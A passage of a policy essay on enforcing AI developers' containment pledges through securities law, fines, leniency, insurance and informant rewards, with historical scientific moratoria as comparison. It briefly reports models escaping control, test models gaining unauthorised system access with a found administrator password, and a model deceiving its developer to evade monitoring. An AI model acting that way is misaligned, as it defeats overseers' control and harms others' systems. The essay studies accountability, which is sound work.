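Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement, which a company must file before selling shares to the public and which includes the prospectus. If the statement contains an important falsehood on the day it takes effect, or leaves out an important fact that the law required, people who bought the shares can sue. The company is liable even if everyone who worked on the statement believed it.

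| What investors need | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement | In anything the company tells the market | In the registration statement, on the day it takes effect |
| Materiality | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Not needed against the company |
| Reliance on the statement | Yes, but courts usually presume it for heavily traded shares | Usually not needed |
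| A loss | They must prove that the falsehood caused it | The company must prove that something else caused it |

Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable under Section 11, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. So before a listing, a few outsiders have access to the company and a reason to ask hard questions. Company A's bankers can ask to see its network logs, which Company B can't do. They probably won't read the logs themselves, but they may well ask a senior engineer whether the sentence about isolation is true.

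Rule 10b-5 also covers private companies. The blood-testing company Theranos never listed its shares, but in 2018 the SEC accused it of raising more than $700 million by fraud, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, gave up control and paid a $500,000 penalty. The rule also applies to OpenAI's sales of employees' shares. Private investors who sue for themselves usually have to prove that they relied on the false statement. In a public market, courts presume that the share price reflects the company's public statements, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Investors then don't each have to prove reliance, so thousands can sue together, which makes a case expensive for the company.

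### Where a suit over Company A's pledge could fail

Suppose Company A lists its shares in January, and in June a newspaper reports that the company's strongest models have been running on an ordinary cluster since the previous autumn.

If Company A's prospectus stated that "we run our strongest unreleased models only in isolation" and that was false, investors have the beginnings of a case. If the company wrote only that it was "deeply committed" to safety, a judge would probably treat that as puffery and dismiss the suit.

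Company A could instead have written "we believe that our isolation is effective". In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case about a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts were lawful, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company hides facts about how it formed the opinion, such as its own lawyers' advice to the contrary. If Company A's security team had warned in writing that the isolation was leaky, "we believe" wouldn't be much protection.

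A promise about the future is harder to challenge in court. Since 1995 a federal statute has protected listed companies' plans and forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. The statute excludes initial public offerings, so it wouldn't cover Company A's first prospectus, but courts apply a similar judge-made doctrine. Neither the statute nor that doctrine would protect a false claim about where the models are running today.

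Company A might also have written nothing about isolation. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that a half-truth violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that investors usually rely on, but silence alone doesn't, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. Section 11 is stricter, because leaving out a legally required fact is enough for liability.

Under Rule 10b-5, investors have to show that somebody meant to deceive them or was reckless. They must do this at the start, with specific facts that make guilt at least as plausible as innocence, and they can't demand the company's documents until a judge is satisfied. This is a serious obstacle when the breach is hidden, though lawyers often get round it by finding former employees who will describe what they saw. Section 11 doesn't require investors to show intent or recklessness for statements in the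 prospectus.

The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that investors must also prove that the falsehood caused them a real loss, which usually means showing that the share price fell when the truth came out. If Company A's shares don't fall in June, investors will recover nothing by either route, however brazen the lie was. That could easily happen, since share prices seem to react little when a firm endangers people who aren't its customers.

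### Safety claims that cost companies money

Investors and the SEC have brought cases over safety claims in other industries, most of them after people had died.

| Company | The statement | What had happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | Its injury rate was better than the industry average | Investors alleged that it understated the rate; an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010 | $265 million to investors |
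| BP | Its damaged well was leaking about 5,000 barrels of oil a day | Government scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000 | $525 million to the SEC, $175 million to investors |
| Vale | Auditors had certified its dams as stable | The SEC alleged that it had manipulated the audits; a dam collapse killed 270 people in 2019 | $55.9 million to the SEC |
| Boeing | The 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | An internal review had found a safety problem after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people | $200 million to the SEC, plus $1 million from its chief executive |
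| Cigna | It had "established policies and procedures" to comply with health insurance rules | Regulators suspended it from enrolling new Medicare customers | Nothing; the court dismissed the case |

Massey had also told investors that safety came first, which a court might well have called puffery, but the injury rate was a specific figure that could be false. In 2012 a federal judge let the investors' case go ahead, and it settled the next year. Prosecutors charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, with deceiving investors by approving a statement that the company didn't condone safety violations. A jury acquitted him of that in 2015 and convicted him only of conspiring to break mine safety rules.

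BP's payments were for statements it made after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, but its earlier safety claims are closer to an AI developer's pledge. Investors alleged that BP had described a new safety system as covering its operations generally, when it didn't cover rigs owned by contractors, including the Deepwater Horizon. (Company A could do something similar by isolating the models on its own servers without disclosing that those on rented servers weren't isolated.) A judge let some of these claims proceed but wouldn't let the investors bring them as a group, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in 2015. Some investors might have bought the shares even if they had known how dangerous the drilling was, so their losses couldn't all be calculated the same way.

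Two of the SEC's cases, against Vale and Boeing, are encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce pledges. Some of Vale's statements were in its sustainability reports, which are written as much for the general public as for investors. Boeing's claim sounds like a boast, but the SEC treated it as misleading because the company knew about the problem and left it out. The SEC accused Boeing only of negligence, under a part of the 1933 Act that private investors generally can't use.

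The court in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) called the suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and found Cigna's statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. But five years earlier, the same court had sided with investors in JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. The company's prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored its waste 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the equipment was then failing to prevent serious pollution. The court held that a description this detailed could reassure a reasonable investor that the measures were mostly working.

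If Company A's prospectus describes an isolated environment with constant logging, a court could apply the same reasoning. A lawyer who has read both cases would advise Company A to describe its safeguards only in general terms, as Cigna described its compliance efforts.

The SEC's first cases over false claims about AI, known as "AI washing", concerned what products could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000. According to the SEC, Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in its investment models, and Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. A third firm, Rimar Capital, and two of its executives paid $310,000 that October. The penalties were small, and a false claim about containment would be harder to detect than one about a product feature. But the cases leave little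 doubt that ordinary fraud law applies to claims about AI.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic is the first company to list its shares after building its reputation on safety pledges. The SEC declared its registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy, so the SEC's declaration isn't an endorsement.

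When the offering closed two days later, buyers had paid $83 a share for 1.127 billion shares, including the underwriters' extra allotment, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those, and the company sold the rest. Damages under Section 11 can't exceed the offer price, so buyers could recover at most about $93.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. They would recover that much only if a falsehood in the document made the shares worthless. Anthropic also sold some shares privately at the same time, and buyers of those would have to rely on the fraud rules.

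Anthropic's IPO filing contains some claims that could turn out to be false and many that couldn't. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that the company says that before each release its Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. If Anthropic had skipped the analysis for one model, investors could point to that claim as false. But the company also says that it decides case by case whether to develop and release models, and that the results "may" lead it to delay one. It could release every model on schedule without making that statement false.

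The Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific. Sharma notes that if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Falsely claiming to have followed that rule could breach Rule 10b-5, but Section 11 covers the policy only as far as the registration statement describes it.

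Most of the safety material in the filing consists of warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Anthropic warns investors that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls", as Nolan reports. It also warns that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline, and that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

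If a developer has warned investors that a model could escape, an investor who sues after an escape would have trouble arguing that the company hid the risk. The warning also weakens any claim that the company's plans were misleading, because the company told readers how those plans might fail. This gives companies an incentive to warn of everything, and the resulting disclosures are often too long to be useful.

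Warning investors of a risk as if it were hypothetical can mislead them when the risk has already come true. An appeals court held this in 2021 in a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2018 Google had found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and kept quiet about it. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and the shares fell. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. This is the nearest precedent for a hidden breach at an AI developer because the secret came out without anyone dying, although the people whose data was exposed were Google's own users.

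Anthropic's lawyers seem to have taken the legal risk of omissions seriously. The company writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills reports that it also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed somebody's personal information. In the amended prospectus of 10 November, eight days before the document took effect, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that automates AI research. Its safety policy might have led it to disclose this anyway, but leaving it out of the prospectus would have been a considerable legal risk.

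The filing could also help investors show that safety matters to people who buy shares, which they would need to do to win. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic's warning that any safety controversy or incident, "whether actual or perceived", could "prove significantly damaging to our business". After that warning, Anthropic would have a hard time arguing that a false statement about containment was immaterial. Lansing also quotes a complaint that regulators have used the company's disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than less open competitors receive. If so, openness can put a company at a disadvantage with regulators even when it keeps the company out of court.

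Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company in its prospectus, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. Anthropic has since delayed its next model on its own, so the prospectus may have understated what its executives were prepared to do. Understating this is legally safer than overstating it, because investors can sue over a sacrifice that a company promised and didn't make.

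No investor appears to have sued Anthropic over its safety statements in the two weeks after the listing, and few would have had a loss to claim. The shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, almost back to the offer price, according to the German financial news report *KI-Debüt mit Dämpfer* (2026). Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price.

Investors must bring a Section 11 claim within a year of discovering the falsehood and no more than three years after the offering. If Anthropic's registration statement had concealed something that came to light in 2030, a Section 11 claim would be too late. Investors can bring Rule 10b-5 claims for up to five years.

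OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026, though Reuters reported in October 2025 that it was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A listing would increase the legal consequences of the kind of omission California alleges, which concerns how often OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. If a registration statement gave too low a figure and the missing incidents were material, OpenAI would be liable under Section 11 even if someone had copied the wrong number by mistake.

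### Whose losses count

Securities law compensates people who paid too much for shares. If one of Company A's models escapes and damages a hospital's computers, the hospital gets nothing from a shareholder suit unless it owned the stock. Investors may also have gained from the broken pledge for years, because skipping isolation brought products to market sooner.

The company or its insurers usually pay the settlement, so current shareholders are in effect paying former ones, and the managers who broke the pledge may lose little. Settlements are also modest next to what a frontier developer could gain. By Cornerstone Research's count, the median securities class action settlement in 2024 was $14 million. In the earlier example, where breaking the pledge was worth $100 million to Company A, a settlement as large as Massey's would add only about $13 million to the expected cost at a 5% chance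 of exposure.

Openly revising a pledge is safer still for the company. If Company A announces in March that it will stop isolating its models, and its shares drop, investors who bought earlier have lost money but nobody has lied to them. To sue, they would have to show that the original pledge was already insincere or false when they bought. In February 2026, nine months before its shares were listed, Anthropic publicly gave up its pledge to pause, so people who bought in November could have read the new policy first.

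Investors can even use this law against a developer that keeps its word. Suppose Company A halts a model because the model's isolation isn't ready. It then misses its revenue forecast, and its shares fall by a fifth. Shareholders may claim that the company knew about the problem and hid it. Company A can protect itself by describing the pledge and its likely cost in the prospectus. Company B would also find that description useful. Sharma recommends that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so that using a safeguard doesn't cause a financial crisis.

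Anyone who bought even one share in the offering could bring a Section 11 claim. By contrast, Sharma reports that outside investors can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends.

Securities law may do more good through the people inside the company. An engineer earns no reward for exposing a broken safety pledge alone, but if the pledge also misled investors, the SEC can pay her between 10% and 30% of what it collects from the company, provided that its penalties exceed $1 million. On a penalty the size of Boeing's, that would be $20 million to $60 million. Once Company A is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects her from retaliation if she reports suspected fraud on shareholders to a federal agency or to her own supervisor. The Supreme Court extended that protection to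 contractors' staff in 2014. She doesn't have to be one of the few employees whose job is to assess catastrophic risk, as she might under SB 53. But she must know of an untrue statement that Company A made to investors, and the company's lawyers will have tried to keep such statements rare.

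## Can a heavy penalty make up for a small chance of being caught?

Nearly every law that could punish Company A for a hidden breach depends on somebody discovering it. Legislators can't easily make discovery more likely, but they can raise a fine by changing one number. If a company cares only about the expected penalty, *pL*, a fine ten times as large makes up for a chance of discovery one tenth as large.

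Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, is the classic statement of this idea. The economist Gary Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from spending their time and money on something else. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. So if offenders care only about the average outcome, a government can spend less on catching them, raise fines in proportion and end up with the same amount of crime. In the extreme case, it would catch almost nobody and impose ruinous fines on the few it caught. To deter a company that gains *G* from a breach, the fine must be at least *G*/*p*, where *p* is the chance of being caught.

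### Which fines would be large enough

Suppose Company A has a turnover of $50 billion and would gain $200 million by secretly dropping its isolation. For simplicity, suppose also that the fine is the only consequence of being caught.

| Chance that Company A has to pay | Smallest fine that deters it | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | 0.4% |
| 33% | $600 million | 1.2% |
| 13% | $1.5 billion | 3% |
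| 4% | $5 billion | 10% |
| 1% | $20 billion | 40% |

California's maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 fails at any level of detection. If Company A were certain to pay it, the breach would still leave the company $199 million better off. A fine of 3% of turnover, the maximum under the EU's AI Act, would be $1.5 billion, which deters if *p* is above about 13%. (The comparison is only about size, because the Act largely exempts models before their release.)

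If 20 people know about the breach and each has a 2% chance of exposing it in a year, *p* is 33%. The expected fine is then about $500 million, and Company A keeps its pledge. But if each has only a 0.2% chance, *p* is 4% and the expected fine is $60 million, far less than Company A would gain from the breach.

An exposed breach also doesn't always lead to a fine, because a regulator has to open a case, prove it and win any appeal. If only half of the exposed breaches end in a full fine, the 33% falls to about 17%, which is barely enough. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. The largest fine under the EU's privacy law, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's turnover, although the law allows 4%.

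### How often hidden wrongdoing comes out

Nobody has measured *p* for broken safety pledges, but there are estimates for corporate fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) bases its estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the scandal at Enron, one of its clients, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers had reason to look for similar fraud among them. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients seem to have been no more dishonest than other companies.

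The method takes frauds that began before the scandal and compares how often they came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, and frauds came to light there three times as often as elsewhere, the usual chance of detection would be a third. The best estimate was 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. The true figure is probably lower, because even intense scrutiny must have missed some frauds. Measuring misconduct by shareholders' fraud suits instead gave 47%, and measuring it by the SEC's enforcement actions gave 52%. All these frauds are alleged, since such cases nearly always settle before anyone proves an intent to deceive.

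If Company A faced the same one-in-three chance of being caught, a fine of $600 million would be enough. But nobody has to audit Company A's containment, so its chance is probably lower. The more useful finding may be that *p* can change quickly. Frauds already well hidden at Andersen's clients became about three times as likely to come out once people had a reason to look. Something similar happened to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, when California's investigators learned of far more incidents than the company had published.

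### When the company can't pay

Becker's argument holds only if the offender can pay the fine. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers offenders who can't. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the damage had been $30,000. In another of Shavell's examples, a nuclear power station could cause billions of dollars of damage. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build it only because the company would never have to pay for most of that damage.

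A frontier developer is far richer than that, but it could also do more harm. Suppose Company A is worth $100 billion, and dropping the isolation gains it $200 million but adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, five times the gain. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, half the gain. It breaks the pledge even if it is certain that a court would hold it responsible for all the harm, and a bad enough catastrophe might leave no court to do that.

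Judges may not go even that far. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability would be unfair or bad for society.

The answer may depend partly on how the law decides who has to pay. Under strict liability a company pays for any accident it causes, and under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to take care. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of an accident each year if it is careful and 15% if it isn't, and can pay at most $1 billion. Under strict liability, being careful cuts its expected bill from $150 million to $100 million, which saves it $50 million. Under negligence, being careful cuts the bill to nothing and saves it the full $150 million. This works only if the court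 can tell whether the company was careful, and a hidden breach conceals that.

### Harsher isn't always more frightening

Stigler (1974, first published 1970) explains in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* why it would be a mistake to threaten every offender with ruin, as Becker's argument implies when taken to its conclusion. If a thief loses his hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. If Company A would face the maximum fine for connecting a small model to the internet for one night, it may as well connect its strongest model too. The fine therefore has to rise with the seriousness of the breach, so the fine for a small breach must be well below the maximum. A small breach that is hard to detect may then be worth the risk.

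People are also reluctant to impose harsh penalties. Becker noted that judges and juries might refuse to convict, in which case raising the fine lowers *p*. English law in the eighteenth century prescribed death for many minor crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that people want a punishment to fit the offence, and a fine of *G*/*p* takes no account of how bad the offence was. A jury might balk at a $5 billion fine for an incident in which nobody was hurt, even if deterrence requires it. Very large fines are sometimes imposed, however. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, though it had already broken one order and could not plead ignorance.

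Evidence also suggests that offenders don't weigh *p* and *L* equally. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes by people with criminal records had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending didn't fall noticeably at 18, when penalties become much harsher. California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests by about 20% among people one conviction away from at least 25 years in prison, but the extra imprisonment probably cost more than the crime it prevented. By contrast, the near-certain prospect of a short stay in jail was very effective at getting people to pay overdue fines.

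These were individuals, many of them young, and a frontier developer with a legal department can weigh the penalty against the chance of being caught more carefully. But one of Nagin's explanations also applies to companies. An arrest brings shame and lost standing whatever the sentence. Exposure would likewise harm Company A whatever the fine, as staff left and investigators asked for its records. Suppose that harm came to $1 billion and the fine to $1.5 billion. Doubling the chance of exposure would double the expected loss, but doubling the fine would raise it by only 60%.

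### A discount for confessing

A heavy fine also gives a company that has broken its pledge a strong reason to keep quiet. With a 20% chance of being fined $1.5 billion, Company A has an expected fine of $300 million if it stays silent, but it would owe the whole $1.5 billion if it confessed and had to pay in full.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out a solution in 1994, which Polinsky and Shavell illustrate with a small example. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is $100. If anyone who confesses pays only $99, offenders will confess, and the law will deter almost as well as before, because breaking it still costs $99. Company A would pay just under $300 million for confessing, which is still more than it gained from the breach. The government saves the cost of an investigation and learns about the problem early. Polinsky and Shavell mention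 toxic leaks, which are easier to clean up if somebody reports them at once. An escaped AI model is probably also easier to deal with if somebody reports it at once.

The discount for confessing has to be large when detection is unlikely. If *p* is 4%, Company A will confess only if doing so costs it less than $60 million, and a penalty that small doesn't deter the breach. Leniency therefore can't make up for a fine that is too low.

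A company can confess only to lapses it knows about. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability may lead developers not to investigate or document risks, because the records might later help somebody sue them. Anthropic's review of its own compliance in 2024 found late and incomplete tests. Lawyers might advise against such a review if every lapse could bring a fine of 3% of turnover.

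The best evidence that leniency works comes from cartels. Since 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess to the US Justice Department before an investigation begins has automatically escaped prosecution. Nathan Miller examined twenty years of cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Discoveries rose soon after the change and then fell below their old level, as expected if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. He estimated that the rate of detection rose by 62% and that cartels formed 59% less often. These figures depend on a model of how cartels behave, since nobody can count the ones that were never found.

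Cartel members have reason to confess because they fear another member will confess first. Company A has no partner in its breach who could do that. But its managers and engineers might fear each other's confessions if the law could punish them personally and spared whoever came forward first.

### Damages multiplied

When an AI model harms somebody, a court could multiply the damages to make up for the cases in which the developer avoids paying. If the chance of having to pay, *p*, is one in three, the court triples the damages. Multiplying the harm by 1/*p* makes the company pay, on average, for all the harm it causes, so it breaks the pledge only if it gains more than others lose. Becker's *G*/*p*, by contrast, is the smallest fine that makes the breach unprofitable, where *G* is the company's gain.

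To set the multiplier, a court would have to know *p*, the chance of being caught, but it sees only the cases that come out. American courts would also resist a large multiplier. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages, the part meant to punish, should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. That limit leaves room for a *p* of about 10%, but not 4%, which would require total damages of 25 times the harm. Multiplied damages also do nothing about a catastrophe that bankrupts the company, because it couldn't pay them.

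In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around that last problem. When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. It would pay while it was still solvent and the victims were alive to sue. But a jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened. Company A's experts might put the chance at one in a million and the victim's experts at one in a hundred, and the damages would differ by a factor of 10,000.

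### Executives who pay themselves

A fine on Company A falls mainly on its shareholders, while the executive who ordered the breach may have left with a bonus. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it can make sense to punish individuals even when their company can afford the fine. A company can at most dismiss its staff or cut their pay, which may not be enough to deter them. Prison also deters people whose wealth is small compared with the harm, and insurance can't take their place in prison.

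American law already does something like this for company accounts. The chief executive of a listed company has to certify them, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for knowingly certifying false ones. A chief executive who had to certify every quarter that the isolation had held would probably question the security team closely before signing.

But prosecutors need stronger proof to imprison a person than to fine a company, so *p* falls as *L* rises. In the Massey Energy case, for example, the jury acquitted Don Blankenship of deceiving investors. Executives can also deliberately avoid finding out, and the blame may then fall on the engineer who changed the network settings. A law that punished honest mistakes would be worse, because some able people would refuse the job and those who took it would have reason to hide errors. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that prison should apply only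 to people who are at fault, because imprisonment burdens everyone and careful people would never face it under that rule.

### Insurance as an inspector

If Company A had to insure itself against the harm it might do to others, the insurer could charge more for risky behaviour. In the earlier example, dropping the isolation would raise the price of full cover against the catastrophe by $1 billion. That is five times what Company A would save, so it would keep the isolation.

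The insurer has to be able to check whether the isolation exists. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and Company A saves $200 million by dropping the isolation. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance can then be worse than none, because a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also distinguishes between insurers that can observe precautions and those that can't, and adds that requirements of this kind can shut out companies with few assets.

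Insurers have an advantage over a regulator because they can refuse to sell a policy until the buyer lets them inspect. But Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap, above which the company is uninsured. The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power by making all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible owner's policy covers. A similar pool for AI would give Company B a financial reason to care about Company A's containment, but Company B still couldn't check it.

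### Paying informants

Rewards can raise *p* directly. If 20 people knew, and a reward raised each person's chance of speaking up from 0.2% to 2%, *p* would rise from 4% to 33%, and the fine needed to deter Company A would fall from $5 billion to $600 million. Dyck and colleagues found in earlier work on whistleblowers that money significantly affects who comes forward.

Rewards can also lead to false accusations. Polinsky and Shavell discuss officials who might frame innocent people to collect a reward. Similarly, an engineer with control over Company A's network could in principle open a connection and report it. More often, an employee might mistake a permitted test for a breach.

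False accusations are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because a company that may be punished anyway gains less by behaving well. Suppose investigators are equally likely to look into Company A whether or not it has kept its pledge, and they reach the wrong verdict one time in ten. An investigation then has a 90% chance of leading to a fine if the company broke its pledge and a 10% chance if it kept it, so keeping the pledge lowers the chance of a fine by 80 percentage points instead of 100. As a result, the $1.5 billion fine deters a breach only if *p* is above about 17%, instead of 13%. Paying informants only after investigators have confirmed the breach from the company's own logs would prevent most of this, but the company would have to keep logs.

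### Penalties before anyone is hurt

The law could punish Company A for running a model outside isolation, whether or not the model did any damage. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing the act with punishing the harm, using the example of a chemical tank that has a 10% chance of bursting and causing $10 million of harm. If the authorities always find out, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine when it bursts, but far more companies can afford the smaller fine. Company A's penalty for the breach would be the $1 billion of expected harm, which it could pay, rather than a trillion dollars, which would be beyond its means.

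Fining companies for the risks they take, whether or not harm follows, is the only one of these remedies that deals fully with companies too poor to pay for a catastrophe. But it makes detection harder, because a weak tank is less noticeable than a burst one. Setting the fine also requires an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree widely about the risks from AI. A regulator could avoid some of the argument by fixing a scale in advance, such as a share of turnover for each week that a model of a given size ran outside isolation.

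SB 53 already works this way, because it penalises a large developer for ignoring its own framework even if nobody is hurt. Its incident-reporting rules are narrower because, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer must report losing control of a model if it leads to death or injury. It may also have to report a model that deceives it to get round monitoring, even without any injury, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But if one of Company A's models got out of an ordinary cluster and hurt nobody, the company might not have to tell the state.

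## Why did some unpoliced scientific moratoria hold and others fail?

Fines and lawsuits work only if somebody enforces them. Scientists have several times agreed to a moratorium, a halt to some kind of dangerous work, with no inspectors and no penalties. A laboratory in Paris could not see inside one in New York, just as Company B cannot see inside Company A. Some of these agreements held and others collapsed.

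### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that if each split released enough neutrons, there might be a chain reaction, which could perhaps be used to make an enormous bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss such results privately and publish nothing if the splitting did release neutrons.

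The plan came close to working, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but then accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing team in Washington promised to withhold its future results. Under the plan, scientists would still send their papers to journals, which would record who was first, and would share manuscripts with participating laboratories.

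Joliot refused in April. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought the Americans had already disclosed results, because a press release had wrongly credited the Washington team with making their discovery first. That team had seen a different, harmless effect. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a similar explanation, that an American letter was published before everyone had joined the agreement. In either case, the French seem to have mistaken an innocent publication for a sign that the pact was failing.

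Szilard wanted to keep withholding results even without the French. He argued that if the Americans kept quiet, they could read Joliot's results while Joliot couldn't read theirs, and he would have to join them. Nobody tested this, because Columbia gave up and asked for its papers to be published. The Americans had delayed publication by only a few weeks. The French published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany used it to alert their governments, which began official research.

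American physicists succeeded a year later, again without the government, which had left them to decide whether to censor themselves. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee would hold back sensitive papers and eventually publish them with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within weeks it controlled everything American journals printed on fission, well before the United States entered the war.

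Several things had changed since 1939. Germany was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading laboratory at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so Breit needed only the Americans to agree. An author who wanted to publish anyway now had to get the paper past an editor who had joined the scheme, and authors lost less by waiting because they were promised that delayed papers would carry their original dates.

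The secrecy may have slowed the German nuclear project. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the wrong answer from their own experiments and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average but may have made little difference, since the project fell far behind for other reasons.

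### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shelved the experiment after other scientists objected. Two years later, a new method made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms, and many laboratories could do what only a few had managed before.

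In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until a conference could assess the danger. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the first type as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second as joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted their provisional rules for federally supported laboratories.

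The pause on recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and no breach of it is known. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes as evidence a recollection by Berg that uses the same words. Berg helped organise the moratorium, so he is not the best witness to its success, and nobody inspected laboratories. But a biologist who ran a forbidden experiment would have gained little without publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. Word would also have spread, as it did in 1971, when Berg's student Janet Mertz described their planned experiment at a summer course.

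The pressure grew once there was money to be made. Yi (2025) shows in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. The application didn't break the moratorium, but few of the scientists at Asilomar knew about it.

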